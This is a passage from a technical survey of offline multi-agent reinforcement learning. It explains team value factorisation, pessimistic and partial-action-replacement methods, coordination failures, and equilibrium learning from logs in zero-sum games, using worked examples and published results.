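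Value estimates can diverge even in tiny games. Yang and colleagues tested a game with two actions per player and a log of 32 matches. BCQ's estimates diverged with four players, who have only 16 joint actions. *Counterfactual Conservative Q Learning for Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shao, Qu and colleagues, 2023) used a game with five players, three actions per player and three states, which makes 729 possible pairs of state and joint action. The log had 1,000 rows but no examples of bad play, because every row earned more than 80% of the maximum reward. An ordinary team method's value estimates grew exponentially on this log.

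### Two good plans that do not mix

A team can also fail without any inflated estimates. Suppose Blue 1 and Blue 2 can each attack the turret (A) or ambush Red 1 (B). In half the logged visits both chose A, and in the other half both chose B. Either plan earns 1, while splitting up would earn 0.

If two clones learn separately, each chooses A half the time. Together they play (A, A) a quarter of the time, (B, B) a quarter of the time, and mismatched actions the other half, although the log contains no mismatches. With five players, all five choose the same action 2 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 6% of the time.

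Two players who learn values separately may still settle on different actions, because neither learns which actions go together. In each player's data, A and B both earned 1 every time, so small random errors decide which one looks better. Pessimism about rare actions does not prevent this, because both actions are common.

### One value for the whole team

Most team methods use *centralised training with decentralised execution*. During training, the program can use the full state and every player's actions, so it can learn from the combinations of actions in the log. During play, each player chooses its actions using only its own observations, without consulting its teammates.

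A table of team values for five players would need 100,000 entries per state. *Value factorisation* avoids this by building the team value from one estimate per player. The simplest form adds them:

Q(a₁, a₂) = Q₁(a₁) + Q₂(a₂)

Five players then need only 50 numbers per state, and the best joint action consists of each player's own best action. QMIX, a widely used method, replaces the sum with a "mixing network" that can combine the estimates in more complicated ways. The network's output, the team value, must never fall when one player's estimate rises, so each player can still choose its own best action.

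Adding the estimates also assigns values to combinations that the log lacks. In the A/B example, fitting the log requires Q₁(A) + Q₂(A) = 1 and Q₁(B) + Q₂(B) = 1. Adding these equations and regrouping the terms shows that the estimated values of (A, B) and (B, A) sum to 2, so they average 1, although both combinations are truly worth 0. More rows of the same two plans would not correct this overestimate, because it comes from the additive form of the estimate.

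*A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and Zhang, 2026) shows a related failure in a two-step game where the log contains every combination of actions equally often. One path always gives a reward of 7, while the other can give 8, but only if the players coordinate. The additive method underestimated the second path and chose the first, whereas a mixing network found the better one.

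But mixing networks are unstable. On an expert log for a simulated four-legged robot controlled by two programs, additive and fully separate estimates stabilized, while those from a mixing network grew exponentially. Lee and colleagues attribute this growth to how strongly the team value responds to the players' estimates. Roughly, if raising those estimates by 1 raises the team value by 1.2, and γ is 0.9, each round of bootstrapping multiplies an error by 1.08. They rescale the values during training by their average size and spread, which doesn't change the values that correct learning would reach.

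Lee and colleagues also found that in teams, advantage-weighted cloning was safer than following the value network's slope, because even small steps outside the logged actions severely reduced performance. One player's slightly unusual action can spoil a plan that the other players are still following. In single-player research, as described earlier, following the slope often produces a better policy than weighted cloning.

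### Learning only from logged combinations

Yang and colleagues' method, *implicit constraint Q-learning* (ICQ), never asks for the value of an unseen combination. Like IQL, it builds its targets only from logged actions and gives more weight to those with high values. An action's weight is proportional to

exp(Q(s′, a′)/α)

where α controls how strongly value matters. In the earlier example of retreating, hitting the turret or chasing Red 2, the plain average of the logged actions' values was 1.3. With α = 0.5, ICQ's weighted average is 1.55, and as α approaches zero it approaches 2.0, the value of a chase.

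For a team, ICQ uses a weighted sum of the players' values, and each player then imitates its own logged actions, again favouring those with high values. Yang and colleagues tested it on small battles in *StarCraft II*, using logs made from a program's training data that mixed three levels of play. ICQ beat team versions of BCQ and CQL, which did poorly, while plain cloning did fairly well.

ICQ protects the value estimates from unseen combinations, but its players still choose separately. In the A/B example, both actions have the same value, so each player imitates both equally and the team splits up half the time. Yang and colleagues also found that avoiding overestimation is not enough. When they removed the part of ICQ that divides the team policy among the players, the team performed poorly even though the estimated value was below the true value.

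### Teammates who will not play as they did

*Offline Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Lu, 2021) considers a harder case, in which each player's log omits the teammates' actions. This might happen when different companies own the robots in a team. The log then shows how well an action worked given how the teammates played at the time, but they may play differently after training.

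Their example is a game with these rewards:

| | Blue 2 plays A (40% of the time) | Blue 2 plays B (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blue 1 plays A (80%) | 1 | 5 |
| Blue 1 plays B (20%) | 6 | 1 |

In Blue 1's log, A earns 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.4 on average and B earns 3.0. In Blue 2's log, A earns 2.0 and B earns 4.2. So Blue 1 chooses A, Blue 2 chooses B, and they get 5. They miss the 6 because, in the logs, when either player took their action from the best pair, their teammate usually didn't take the matching one.

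Jiang and Lu make each player optimistic about its teammates. Their method first treats all results recorded after an action as equally likely, then gives more weight to those with higher values. With the rewards in this game, Blue 1's estimate rises to (6 × 6 + 1 × 1)/7 = 5.3 for B but only 4.3 for A. Blue 2 gets 5.3 for A and 4.3 for B. The players then choose the combination worth 6.

This works only if the teammates improve. If Blue 2 is a person who keeps playing B 60% of the time, Blue 1 was right to prefer A and loses 0.4 per game by being optimistic. The method may also treat a lucky result as evidence of cooperation, since a good result that happened once counts as much as a bad one that happened a hundred times.

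### Pessimism in a team

Pan, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Plan Better Amid Conservatism*, gave each player its own CQL learner in a game where n players must cover n landmarks without colliding. CQL's improvement over the behaviour policy shrank as the team grew from one player to five. The improvement did not shrink in a version that did not require cooperation, so the number of learners did not by itself cause the decline.

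Pan and colleagues blame the step that turns values into a policy. Suppose Blue 1's estimated value has a small peak at an aim of −0.4 and a higher one at 0.6. A policy that starts at −0.5 and follows the slope upward stops at the small peak, and one player stuck this way can make the whole team's plan fail.

Their method, OMAR, searches more widely. It samples a set of actions, shifts the sampling towards those with high values, and repeats this several times. It then trains the policy to maximise

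(1 − τ)Q(o, π(o)) − τ(π(o) − â)²

where o is the player's observation, â is the best action found and τ sets how strongly the search guides the policy. TD3+BC has a similar formula but uses the logged action in place of â. OMAR can therefore move further from poor logged play, but it depends more on the pessimistic values being right wherever the search goes.

Applying CQL directly to joint actions causes the opposite problem, too much pessimism. As described earlier, a policy that always takes an action with logged frequency p gets a penalty of α(1/p − 1). If five players each choose an action that has a 10% frequency in the logs, and the logged players acted independently, the joint frequency is 0.00001. With α = 0.1, the penalty is about 10,000, compared with 0.9 for a single player. *B3C* (2025) also warns that a simple joint penalty can become excessive as the number of players grows.

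Shao and colleagues' *counterfactual conservative Q-learning* (CFCQL) penalises unusual actions one player at a time. It replaces Blue 1's action with a sampled one, leaves the others' actions as logged, and lowers the value of that combination. It does the same for each of the other players and takes a weighted average of the penalties. In the five-player example, the penalty is 0.9 again. Shao and colleagues proved that the estimate of the policy's value is still a lower bound if α is large enough.

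In the A/B example, CFCQL can lower the value of a mismatch, because changing one player's action in (A, A) produces (A, B). If the log has five players who either all chose A or all chose B, it contains two of the 32 possible combinations. Another ten differ from a logged combination in one player's action. The other 20, such as three players on A and two on B, differ in at least two players' actions, so the penalty never samples them directly.

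### Changing only some of the actions

*Partial action replacement* applies a similar idea to the value target. When ordinary Q-learning values the next state, it switches every player to the action that the new policy would choose. Jin and Montana (2025), in *Partial Action Replacement*, switch only k of the n players, chosen at random, and leave the others' actions as logged. The target is

r + γQ(s′, a′⁽ᵏ⁾)

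where a′⁽ᵏ⁾ is the partly changed joint action. Suppose that in the next logged row, Blue 1 retreats while Blue 2 and Blue 3 hit the turret, and the new policy would have all three chase Red 2. With k = 1, the target might use the value of Blue 1 chasing while the others hit the turret. That combination may be missing from the log, but it differs from a logged one in only one place.

The theory measures a player's change as the *total variation* between its old and new policies, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in their action probabilities. If a player that either attacks or retreats used to attack in 50% of visits and now attacks in 60%, the total variation is 0.1.

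If the logged players acted independently given the state, these changes add up. When five players each change by 0.02, the chance that at least one does something different is at most 5 × 0.02 = 10%, no matter how many joint actions there are. Changes also accumulate over time, since a different action leads to different states. Jin and Montana proved that the resulting shift in the states and actions is at most

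γ/(1 − γ) × (sum of the changes of the players who switched)

The error in the policy's estimated value has a similar bound, with a factor of 4γ/(1 − γ)² in front of the sum, plus terms for the policy's distance from the best one and for ordinary learning errors. The bound grows linearly with the number of players who deviate.

The bound's linear growth is more informative than its size. With γ = 0.9, the factor is 360, so five changes of 0.02 allow an error of 36, even though the theory assumes rewards between −1 and 1, which keeps true values between −10 and 10 and therefore at most 20 apart. The limit on k also applies only during training. In a match, all five players use their new policies at once and may produce combinations that were in neither the log nor the targets.

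Jin and Montana found that always changing just one player's action scored higher than CFCQL on logs of random play, by 77.7 to 62.2 in one game and 89.9 to 68 in another. On expert logs it scored lower, by 97.2 to 112 and 106.5 to 119.7. Changing one action at a time never shows the value of a new move that works only when two players make it together.

Their main algorithm, SPaCQL, therefore mixes the targets for every k from 1 to n. It trains ten value networks, measures how much they disagree about each partly changed action, and weights each target in inverse proportion to that disagreement. For three players, disagreements of 0.5, 1 and 2 for k = 1, 2 and 3 would give weights of 57%, 29% and 14%, so the average number of changed actions would be about 1.6.

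### When teammates do not act independently

Players on good teams do not act independently, and Jin and Montana extend their theory to cover this. They again use total variation, this time to measure how far the logged joint actions are from those of independent players with the same habits, and call the largest distance κ. It is 0 for independent players and at most 1. The bound then uses the sum of the players' changes plus κ.

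In the A/B example, κ is 0.5, because independent players would produce each of the four combinations a quarter of the time, whereas the log contains only two of them, each half the time. With five players who either all choose A or all choose B, κ is 0.94. This means κ can rise as a coordinated team grows, although the number of players does not appear in the formula and Jin and Montana describe the penalty as independent of it. At γ = 0.9, a κ of 0.94 adds 338 to a bound that is uninformative above 20.

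When teammates coordinate, changing many actions can be better than changing few. Suppose the new policy has all five players choose A, but in half of the logged rows everyone chose B. Switching one player in those rows creates a combination that never occurred, while switching all five creates (A, A, A, A, A), which is common in the log. Jin and Montana acknowledge that partial replacement may work poorly for tightly coordinated play, and SPaCQL gave more weight to larger changes on expert logs.

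Human teams are likely to violate the independence assumption for the reasons given in the previous section. If a voice call prompts all five players to attack and the log omits the call, their actions will be correlated even across visits to states that look identical in the log. Recording the call in the state would remove this particular correlation. Five people playing one match do not provide the independent human demonstrations that Jin and Montana mention as a suitable source of data.

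### Learning how many actions to change

Jin and Montana (2026), in *Learning Partial Action Replacement in Offline MARL*, train a separate policy to choose k for each state. This policy's reward is higher for changes with high estimated values and lower when the value networks disagree. Each update uses one value of k instead of all of them, so training takes less computation.

The table shows averages of published scores for four simulated tasks: three small games and a running robot with several programs controlling its joints. A score of 100 corresponds to expert play. "Joint CQL" is CQL applied to the combined actions of all the teammates.

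| Source of log | Joint CQL | OMAR | CFCQL | SPaCQL | Learned k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 67.6 | 113.8 | 117.1 | 111.5 | 115.7 |
| Half-trained policy | 47.1 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 77.2 | 86.5 |
| History of a training run | 21.9 | 46.4 | 64.1 | 79.6 | 90.8 |
| Random play | 22.0 | 16.2 | 62.1 | 76.4 | 76.7 |

Partial replacement helped most on poor or mixed logs, where the players were least coordinated. On expert logs, CFCQL did slightly better. The version with a learned k scored best on 21 of the 32 logs, which included *StarCraft II* battles, though its results on the battles often varied widely between training runs. On one battle log it won 37% of the time, with a standard deviation of 41 points.

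Disagreement among the networks can reduce the reward for choosing k by at most half, so an untested combination with a false value of 5.0 still gets a reward of at least 2.5, more than a familiar combination correctly valued at 2.0. The method also still picks at random which players change, so it cannot learn that Blue 1 and Blue 2 should always switch together.

### Responding to teammates as they are now

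A team can learn a bad policy even with perfect estimates of how valuable each combination of actions is. *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL* (Tilbury et al., 2024) examines methods that improve each player's policy by pairing that player's new actions with the actions its teammates took in the log. Suppose Blue 1 chooses a number x and Blue 2 chooses y, both between −1 and 1, and the team's reward is x × y. In the log, x is usually −0.5 and y is usually 0.5.

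Blue 1 raises x to 1 because the logged y is positive. Blue 2 lowers y to −1 because the logged x is negative. Each has responded correctly to the other's old behaviour, but together they get −1, the worst possible reward. Tilbury and colleagues propose training more often on rows whose joint actions resemble what the team would do now. Both versions of partial action replacement also update each player's policy against logged teammates, so they may fail in the same way.

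Another solution, used by *AlberDICE* (2023), is to improve one player's policy at a time while holding the others' current policies fixed. In the A/B example, once Blue 1 is more likely to choose A, Blue 2's best response is also A. AlberDICE also estimates how much more or less often each logged situation would occur under the new policies, which helps it avoid combinations that the log lacks.

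*Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via In-Sample Sequential Policy Optimization* (2024) also updates the players in turn, but learns only from logged actions. If Blue 1 has settled on A, the rows where Blue 1 chose A matter most for Blue 2's update. Blue 2 chose A in all of those rows, so it learns to choose A too.

Updating one player at a time can leave a team with the worse plan. If (A, A) were worth 2 and (B, B) were worth 1, a team that had settled on B would stay there, because either player would lose by switching alone. The sequential method is meant to avoid settling too early by keeping rarer logged actions under consideration.

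*Sequence models* have players take turns during play, with each player choosing an action after seeing the earlier players' choices. In the A/B example, such a model could learn to choose A for Blue 1 half the time and always give Blue 2 the same action as Blue 1, which reproduces the log without any mismatches. The benefit comes from sharing actions, not from the type of network. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an earlier transformer that predicts each player's action from that player's own history, so its players could still choose mismatched actions.

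*Oryx* (2025) combines a sequence model with ICQ's update for large teams. Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared it with sequence models trained by cloning and by CQL. They tested all three on unseen tasks, such as warehouses with new layouts and different numbers of robots. Training on several tasks instead of one raised performance on these tasks 3.2-fold on average, and adding tasks helped much more than adding rows of data. The models that learned values generally did better than the cloned model, especially when the logs were of mixed quality.

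These models share everyone's observations and choices during play, which is possible when one program controls the whole team. A program that plays Blue 1 alongside human teammates has to predict their choices instead, using what it can observe.

### New play for a team

When a team can collect new games, its players may not all be ready to leave their offline policies at the same time. Song and Yang (2026), in *Sim2O*, keep a frozen copy of each player's offline policy beside one that continues to learn. Both policies propose an action for each player, so a team of five has 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, while a method that switches the whole team at once would consider only two.

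Sim2O starts with the new policies' proposals, then goes through the players in random order and tries replacing each player's new proposal with its offline one. At each step it keeps a few combinations, favouring those with high team values. On simulated robots with joints controlled by several programs, it did better than the methods Song and Yang compared it with.

Mixing old and new proposals can also create mismatches. If the offline policies favour A and the new ones favour B, most of the 32 mixtures have some players choosing A and others choosing B. New games can correct a false value for such a mixture. But Sim2O needs the team value and every player's proposals at each move, so it too assumes that one program controls all the players.

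### How much progress is real?

The published scores may exaggerate how much the newer methods improve on older ones. In *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL through Standardised Baselines and Evaluation*, Formanek and colleagues (2024) compared carefully built versions of simple methods with the best published results. The simple methods matched or beat those results on 35 of 47 logs.

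A method's score can depend heavily on who runs it, as OMAR's results show. Pan and colleagues reported that OMAR clearly beat ICQ and scored 113.5 on an expert log for the running robot. *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Global-to-Local Value Regularization* (2023), which introduced a competing method, reported average returns of −207 for OMAR and 2,956 for ICQ on an expert log for the same kind of robot. The two papers used different logs and scoring scales, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but scale alone is unlikely to explain a change from near-expert play to a negative return.

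Both papers on partial action replacement took the scores of competing methods from earlier publications. The 2026 paper also reports results with k fixed at n, so that every player switches. The two results, 52.2 ± 9.6 and 0.40 ± 0.10, are identical to CFCQL's published scores on the same logs. They may therefore not come from new runs that differ only in how k is chosen, and some of the apparent gain from learning k could have other causes.

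Some 2026 studies respond to these doubts with more controlled comparisons. Lee and colleagues varied the factorisation, the value learning and the policy step separately, and found that the value-learning method mattered least. Hidaoui and colleagues, whose team includes Formanek, used the same network for all three of their sequence models and changed only the training objective. But they reported the best version of each model from training, which they chose by playing the test tasks rather than by using the logs alone.

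## Opponents: what a log must contain, from 2022

The team methods above treat the opponents, Red, as part of the environment and assume they play as they did in the log. These methods therefore rate any policy that does well against the logged Red as good, even though Red can adapt in a real match. The theory of this problem is clearest with one player on each side, so we start with a duel between Blue 1 and Red 1.

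### Beating the log or resisting any opponent

Suppose the logged opponents in rock-paper-scissors chose rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, always playing paper averages 0.25 per game against them, more than any other policy. But an opponent who notices will switch to scissors and win every game. Choosing each option a third of the time averages 0 against any opponent, so it can't be exploited, but it also doesn't take advantage of opponents who play rock too often.

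Always playing paper is the *best response* to the logged opponents, and ordinary offline reinforcement learning aims for such a policy. *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2024) notes that benchmarks such as Hokoff applied single-player methods in this way. Chen, Xie and colleagues argue that these policies overfit to fixed opponents, and that learning to beat the weak players in a log helps little against good ones.

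*Offline Equilibrium Finding* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a table-tennis player preparing to meet an unfamiliar rival. The player can watch the rival's old matches, but a plan that exploits the habits in them may fail if the rival changes tactics. It is safer to look for a strategy that holds up whatever the rival does.

Let V(μ, ν) be Blue's expected score when Blue follows policy μ and Red follows policy ν. The game is zero-sum, so Blue wants V to be high and Red wants it to be low. A pair of policies (μ\*, ν\*) is a *Nash equilibrium* if neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. Every equilibrium of such a game gives Blue the same score, V\*, called the value of the game. The *exploitability* of Blue's policy is

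V\* − min V(μ, ν′)

where the minimum is over everything Red might do. Always playing paper has an exploitability of 1. For a pair of policies, the *duality gap* is

max V(μ′, ν) − min V(μ, ν′)

which adds up the exploitability of both sides. It is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

### One missing combination

*When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) uses a small example to show that a log can contain the equilibrium without being enough to identify it. The paper's game has two unnamed actions per player. In this version, Blue 1 can hold back or dive past the turret, and Red 1 can set a trap or retreat. The numbers are Blue's chances of winning.

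| | Red traps | Red retreats |
|---|---|---|
| Blue holds | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Blue dives | Never logged | 0.75 |

If the trap always defeats the dive, the missing number is 0. Red then does better by trapping whatever Blue does, so Blue's best response is to hold. The equilibrium is hold and trap, with a value of 0.25. If the dive always defeats the trap, the missing number is 1. Blue then does better by diving whatever Red does, so Red's best response is to retreat. The equilibrium is dive and retreat, with a value of 0.75.

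The log looks the same in both cases, so more matches of the same kind would not help. A learner that picks the wrong equilibrium has a duality gap of 0.75. If it has each side choose evenly between its two actions, the gap is 0.25 in either case, and Cui and Du proved that no algorithm can guarantee a smaller one. The problem is the same if Red moves after seeing Blue's choice.

The log contains both possible equilibria. Covering the best policy would have been enough for a single learner, but an equilibrium is defined by comparing each player's strategy with the others that player could have chosen.

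### Unilateral coverage

Cui and Du identified the condition as *unilateral coverage*, meaning that the log must cover an equilibrium and every case in which one player departs from it while the other does not. The combination missing from the table, dive and trap, is such a case for both candidate equilibria. Blue reaches it from hold and trap by switching to dive, and Red reaches it from dive and retreat by switching to trap.

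Unilateral coverage can require much less than a complete log. If each of two players has ten actions and the equilibrium uses one action for each player, the log must contain only 19 of the 100 combinations. But in rock-paper-scissors the equilibrium uses all three actions, so the log must contain all nine combinations. Games that reward unpredictability therefore tend to need more data. The condition also applies to whole matches. If Red departs from the equilibrium early on, the match may enter positions that equilibrium play would never reach, and the log must also contain Blue's equilibrium play in those positions.

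Cui and Du proved that no weaker coverage condition is enough for every game, but some games need less coverage. For example, if a logged pair of actions always wins for Blue, the log doesn't need to include Blue's other actions.

### Pessimism on both sides

To prove that unilateral coverage is also sufficient, Cui and Du designed *pessimistic Nash value iteration*. It starts with the last decision of the match and works back to the first. For each state and each pair of actions, it calculates a low and a high estimate of Blue's score:

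low = reward + average low value of the next state − b

high = reward + average high value of the next state + b

The margin b shrinks as the log contains more examples of that state and pair of actions. In the basic version it is

b = 4√(H²ι/m)

where H is the number of decisions in a match, m is the number of examples, and ι is a logarithmic term that grows slowly. The algorithm also keeps every estimate within the range of possible scores.

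Each state now has two small tables like the one above, and the algorithm finds an equilibrium of each. It takes Blue's policy from the table of low estimates and Red's from the table of high estimates, which are pessimistic for Red because Red wants Blue's score to be low.

With plenty of data on the three logged combinations, the missing number in the example would be 0 in the low table and 1 in the high table. Blue would hold and Red would retreat. Holding guarantees Blue at least 0.25 in either game. But this pair of policies has a duality gap of 0.5 in both games, so pessimism gives Blue a safe policy here without finding the equilibrium.

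With unilateral coverage, the method does approach an equilibrium. Blue's loss is at most twice the sum of the margins met when Blue plays the equilibrium and Red plays something else. Those are matches that the log covers, so the margins shrink as it grows. For a refined version of the algorithm, the duality gap is at most about

√(C\*SABH³/n)

where n is the number of matches, S the number of states, and A and B the numbers of actions for Blue and Red. Halving the gap takes four times as many matches. C\* measures how rare the necessary combinations are in the log. In a game of one decision, if holding is Blue's equilibrium action and the log pairs it with a trap once in 1,000 matches, C\* is at least 1,000. The number of matches needed for a given bound rises in proportion.

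### When nobody tried the refuting reply

A log of human matches could easily have the same gap as the table. Suppose everyone retreats from a dive because everyone else does. The dive wins 75% of the time in the log, so a learner recommends it. After the policy is released, some opponent tries the trap, finds that it works, and tells others.

This differs from the solo attack on the crystal, where the learner's own action was missing from the log. Dives are common in this log, so a method that is pessimistic only about Blue's rare actions won't lower their estimated value. The learner also has to be pessimistic about replies that Red never made. More matches help only if they include players who behave differently.

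Matches played by weak or experimental players may therefore be valuable, because these players try replies that strong players have ruled out or never considered. Keeping only the best players' matches, one of the fixes described earlier, could remove the only examples of a trap. If strong players avoid the dive because they know about the trap, their matches will contain neither the dive nor the trap.

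### Solving a game from its log

Li and colleagues proposed a practical way to look for an equilibrium. They train a neural network to predict what happens after any action, including the next state, every player's reward and the legal moves. An existing equilibrium-finding program then runs on the network instead of the real game.

One such program is PSRO (policy space response oracles). It keeps a collection of policies for each player, estimates a small table of their scores against one another, and finds an equilibrium of that table. It then trains a new best response to the equilibrium mixture, adds it to the collection, and repeats. Inside a learned model, a new policy might succeed only because the model is wrong. If the network wrongly predicts that a dive survives a trap, PSRO will train policies that rely on that prediction.

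Nguyen and Wellman adapt PSRO to avoid parts of the game that the log covers poorly. Their method trains several models and subtracts a penalty from the reward where the models' predictions differ. In some training episodes, the opponent acts at random and the learner tries only to keep these differences small. This favours policies whose results the log shows against many different replies by the opponent. The method also chooses mixtures of policies by their worst-case regret, which is the most a player might gain by switching away from the mixture, calculated from the models' highest and lowest predictions.

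The tests used a two-player bargaining game in which players take turns proposing how to divide some items, and each player knows only their own valuations. The logs contained 500 to 2,000 machine-played games. Nguyen and Wellman's method tended to find solutions closer to equilibrium than the methods they compared it with.

*Offline fictitious self-play*, by Chen and colleagues, does not need a model of the game. In ordinary fictitious play, each player repeatedly learns a best response to the average of the opponent's past policies, and in two-player zero-sum games these averages approach an equilibrium. Learning each best response normally requires new games against the new opponent. Chen and colleagues instead reweight the logged rows so that the log resembles those games.

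A row's weight is the probability that the new opponent would have made the moves leading up to it, divided by the same probability for the logged opponent. If the logged Red trapped 10% of the time and the new Red traps 50% of the time, rows with a trap get a weight of 5 and rows with a retreat get 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. These ratios multiply during a match, so a row that follows five traps has a weight of 3,125. In a long match, a few rows can dominate the training. If the logged Red never set a trap, reweighting can't help, because the log has no rows with traps to weight.

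The method learns each best response with an ordinary offline algorithm, such as CQL or BCQ. Chen and colleagues tested the need for such an algorithm by adding a second version of rock to rock-paper-scissors. The log contained the new action only once, in a win over scissors. Without pessimism, the learner chose the new action every time, a strategy that always loses to paper. With CQL's penalty, the learner came close to an equilibrium.

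Pessimism can also be excessive. In another of their logs, one player had only chosen rock, and the other could always answer with paper. The first player was already getting the worst possible result, so any untested action was worth trying, and a smaller penalty gave a better solution.

Chen and colleagues also used five logs of Leduc Hold'em, a small version of poker, with 10,000 machine-played games in each. All versions of their method were less exploitable than the alternatives, including cloning and Li and colleagues' approach. They left out Li and colleagues' step of mixing in a cloned policy, because choosing the best mixture requires testing in the real game. When a log had gaps, Li and colleagues' policies often chose actions missing from it.

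A strategy can be exploitable even if it avoids every action missing from the log. Chen and colleagues computed near-equilibria of only the part of poker that each log covered. When a log had gaps, these strategies were highly exploitable in the full game, where opponents can make moves that the log lacks.

### Copying players who are already at equilibrium

Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025) show in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* that cloning logged players who were at an equilibrium can fail to recover it, however large the log. Li and colleagues, by contrast, say that cloning would easily recover the equilibrium.

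Their example has three states. In the first, Red chooses between a quiet second state, where nobody scores, and a third state, where the players compete in a small game that favours Blue. At equilibrium, Red always chooses the quiet state. The log therefore has no examples of Blue's play in the third state, so a clone of Blue has nothing to imitate there. Red can exploit the clone by going to the third state, although going there would have been a mistake against the original player.

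For any method that only imitates a fixed log, there is a game of this kind where the expected duality gap is at least (H − 1)/60, where H is the number of decisions in the game. This bound does not depend on the amount of data. If each reward is between −1 and 1, the gap in a game with 61 decisions is at least 1.

Logs of human experts may have the same kind of gap. Experts avoid positions they know are lost, so their matches rarely show how to punish someone who enters one. A clone trained on these matches may play well against experts but badly against a beginner who makes an unusual mistake, or a strong player who makes the same move on purpose.

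Cloning does work if the log covers every position that such opponents could force, including opponents whose play would be foolish against the expert. Freihaut and colleagues show that the data it then needs for a duality gap of ε grows as 1/ε², and that no other pure imitation method can improve on this rate. Their own algorithm avoids the coverage requirement by querying the expert in the new positions it reaches, which isn't possible for a learner with only a log.

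### Tying both players to a reference policy

Most of the theory up to 2025 used explicit pessimism, with a guaranteed gap that shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of rows in the log. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) instead uses a penalty for departing from a fixed *reference policy*, and its guaranteed gap shrinks as 1/n. With 10,000 rows, 1/√n is 0.01 and 1/n is 0.0001, though the size of each gap also depends on the constants that multiply these terms.

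The penalty uses the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. In the new game, Blue tries to maximise and Red to minimise

payoff − KL(Blue's policy, reference)/η + KL(Red's policy, reference)/η

where η sets how freely the players may depart from the reference. Blue's best reply then gives each action a probability proportional to

reference probability × exp(η × estimated value)

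Suppose the reference is a clone of human players who dive 10% of the time, and the estimated values are 0.75 for diving and 0.5 for holding. Blue then dives 15% of the time with η = 2 and 94% of the time with η = 20. An action that the reference never takes keeps a probability of zero, whatever its estimated value.

The algorithm estimates the payoffs from the log by least squares, with no penalty for uncertainty, and finds the equilibrium of the KL-regularized game. A second version finds this equilibrium by self-play on the estimated payoffs, which requires no new games.

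The rate is faster because the policies change smoothly in response to payoff errors. In an ordinary game, a tiny error in the payoffs can switch Blue from always holding to always diving. With the KL terms, the policies move by at most 2η times the size of the error. Close to the equilibrium, moving a policy by a distance d increases the loss by an amount proportional to d². The payoff errors shrink roughly as 1/√n, so the loss shrinks as 1/n. Errors for cases where both players depart from the equilibrium cancel out in the proof because the game is zero-sum.

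This leaves errors for cases where only one player departs, so the result still requires unilateral coverage. In the dive-and-trap example, a reference cloned from the log would include all four individual actions, but the value of diving into a trap would still be unknown. If no Red player had ever set a trap, the reference would exclude traps. The guarantee would then not apply to an opponent who sets one, because it covers only opponents who use the reference's actions.

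The guarantee also applies only to the game with the KL terms, not to the original game. At an exact equilibrium of the game with KL terms, an opponent in the original game may still gain up to log(1/p)/η by switching to an action with reference probability p. If payoffs range from −1 to 1, p is 0.01 and η is 10, that gain can reach 0.46. Raising η reduces it, but the bound from Zhang and colleagues contains a factor of η + η³. If η grows with the size of the log to balance the two effects, the guaranteed gap in the original game shrinks only as 1/n^(1/4), which is slower than with pessimism. Actual results may be better than the guarantee, but the 1/n rate does not show that the method solves the original game faster.

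Zhang and colleagues' result covers games with a single decision. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, report the same rate for longer games, but their theorem has a very restrictive condition. If α is the smallest nonzero probability in the reference policy, the condition amounts to

η + log(1/α) ≤ 1/(4H²)

The right side is at most 0.25. A reference policy that ever mixes two actions has an α of at most 0.5, so log(1/α) is at least 0.69. As stated, the theorem therefore excludes every such policy, including any realistic model of human play.

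Diplomacy agents, including Cicero, used a related idea in 2022. They penalised departures from a model of human play so that they would get stronger while remaining comprehensible to human players. But Cicero also learned from new games, which a learner with only a log can't do.

### From two players to two teams

The two-player theory extends to teams most directly if a single program controls each team. Blue and Red are then two players, each choosing a joint action for its team. With five players a side and ten actions each, A and B both rise from 10 to 100,000. The product AB in Cui and Du's bound rises from 100 to 10 billion, so the same guarantee requires 100 million times as many matches, even if nothing else changes. For an equilibrium without random choices, the log must contain 199,999 pairs of joint actions in each state.

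Treating the ten people as separate players requires far less data, because the log then has to cover only the equilibrium and each single player's departures from it, which is 91 combinations per state. However, this kind of equilibrium protects only against one person changing their play, so five opponents who switch to a new plan together might still beat it.

*Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) lists proofs that certain methods converge to an equilibrium between a team and a single adversary, but those methods do not learn from a fixed log. As of late 2026, there seems to be no equivalent of Cui and Du's result designed for games between two teams.

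Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) give theory for many separate players in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*. They assume unilateral coverage and learn from each player's preferences between pairs of recorded games, where an attacker may have altered some of the data. They can bound their solution's distance from a Nash equilibrium, but computing that solution is intractable. Their faster algorithm instead finds a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which a shared signal determines what each player should do and no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore it. Teammates might arrange such a signal among themselves, but they would be unlikely to share it with their opponents.

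Checking a model of the game on held-out matches can also give false confidence. Wang, Cao and Tang (2026), in *Rank Without an Oracle*, consider a model that wrongly predicts what happens when two players both take a certain action. If each takes it independently in 10% of rows, the error affects 1% of the log. If one of them switches to always taking it, the error affects 10% of games. If that player never took the action in the log, reweighting the rows cannot reveal the error.

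Wang and colleagues therefore test each model on the departures that matter, and their method returns no answer if the log does not support them. In simulated games with three, five and eight players, the share of games with an answer fell sharply when coverage was weak. The method also requires the probabilities with which the logged players chose their actions, which are unknown for human matches.

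### Hidden information

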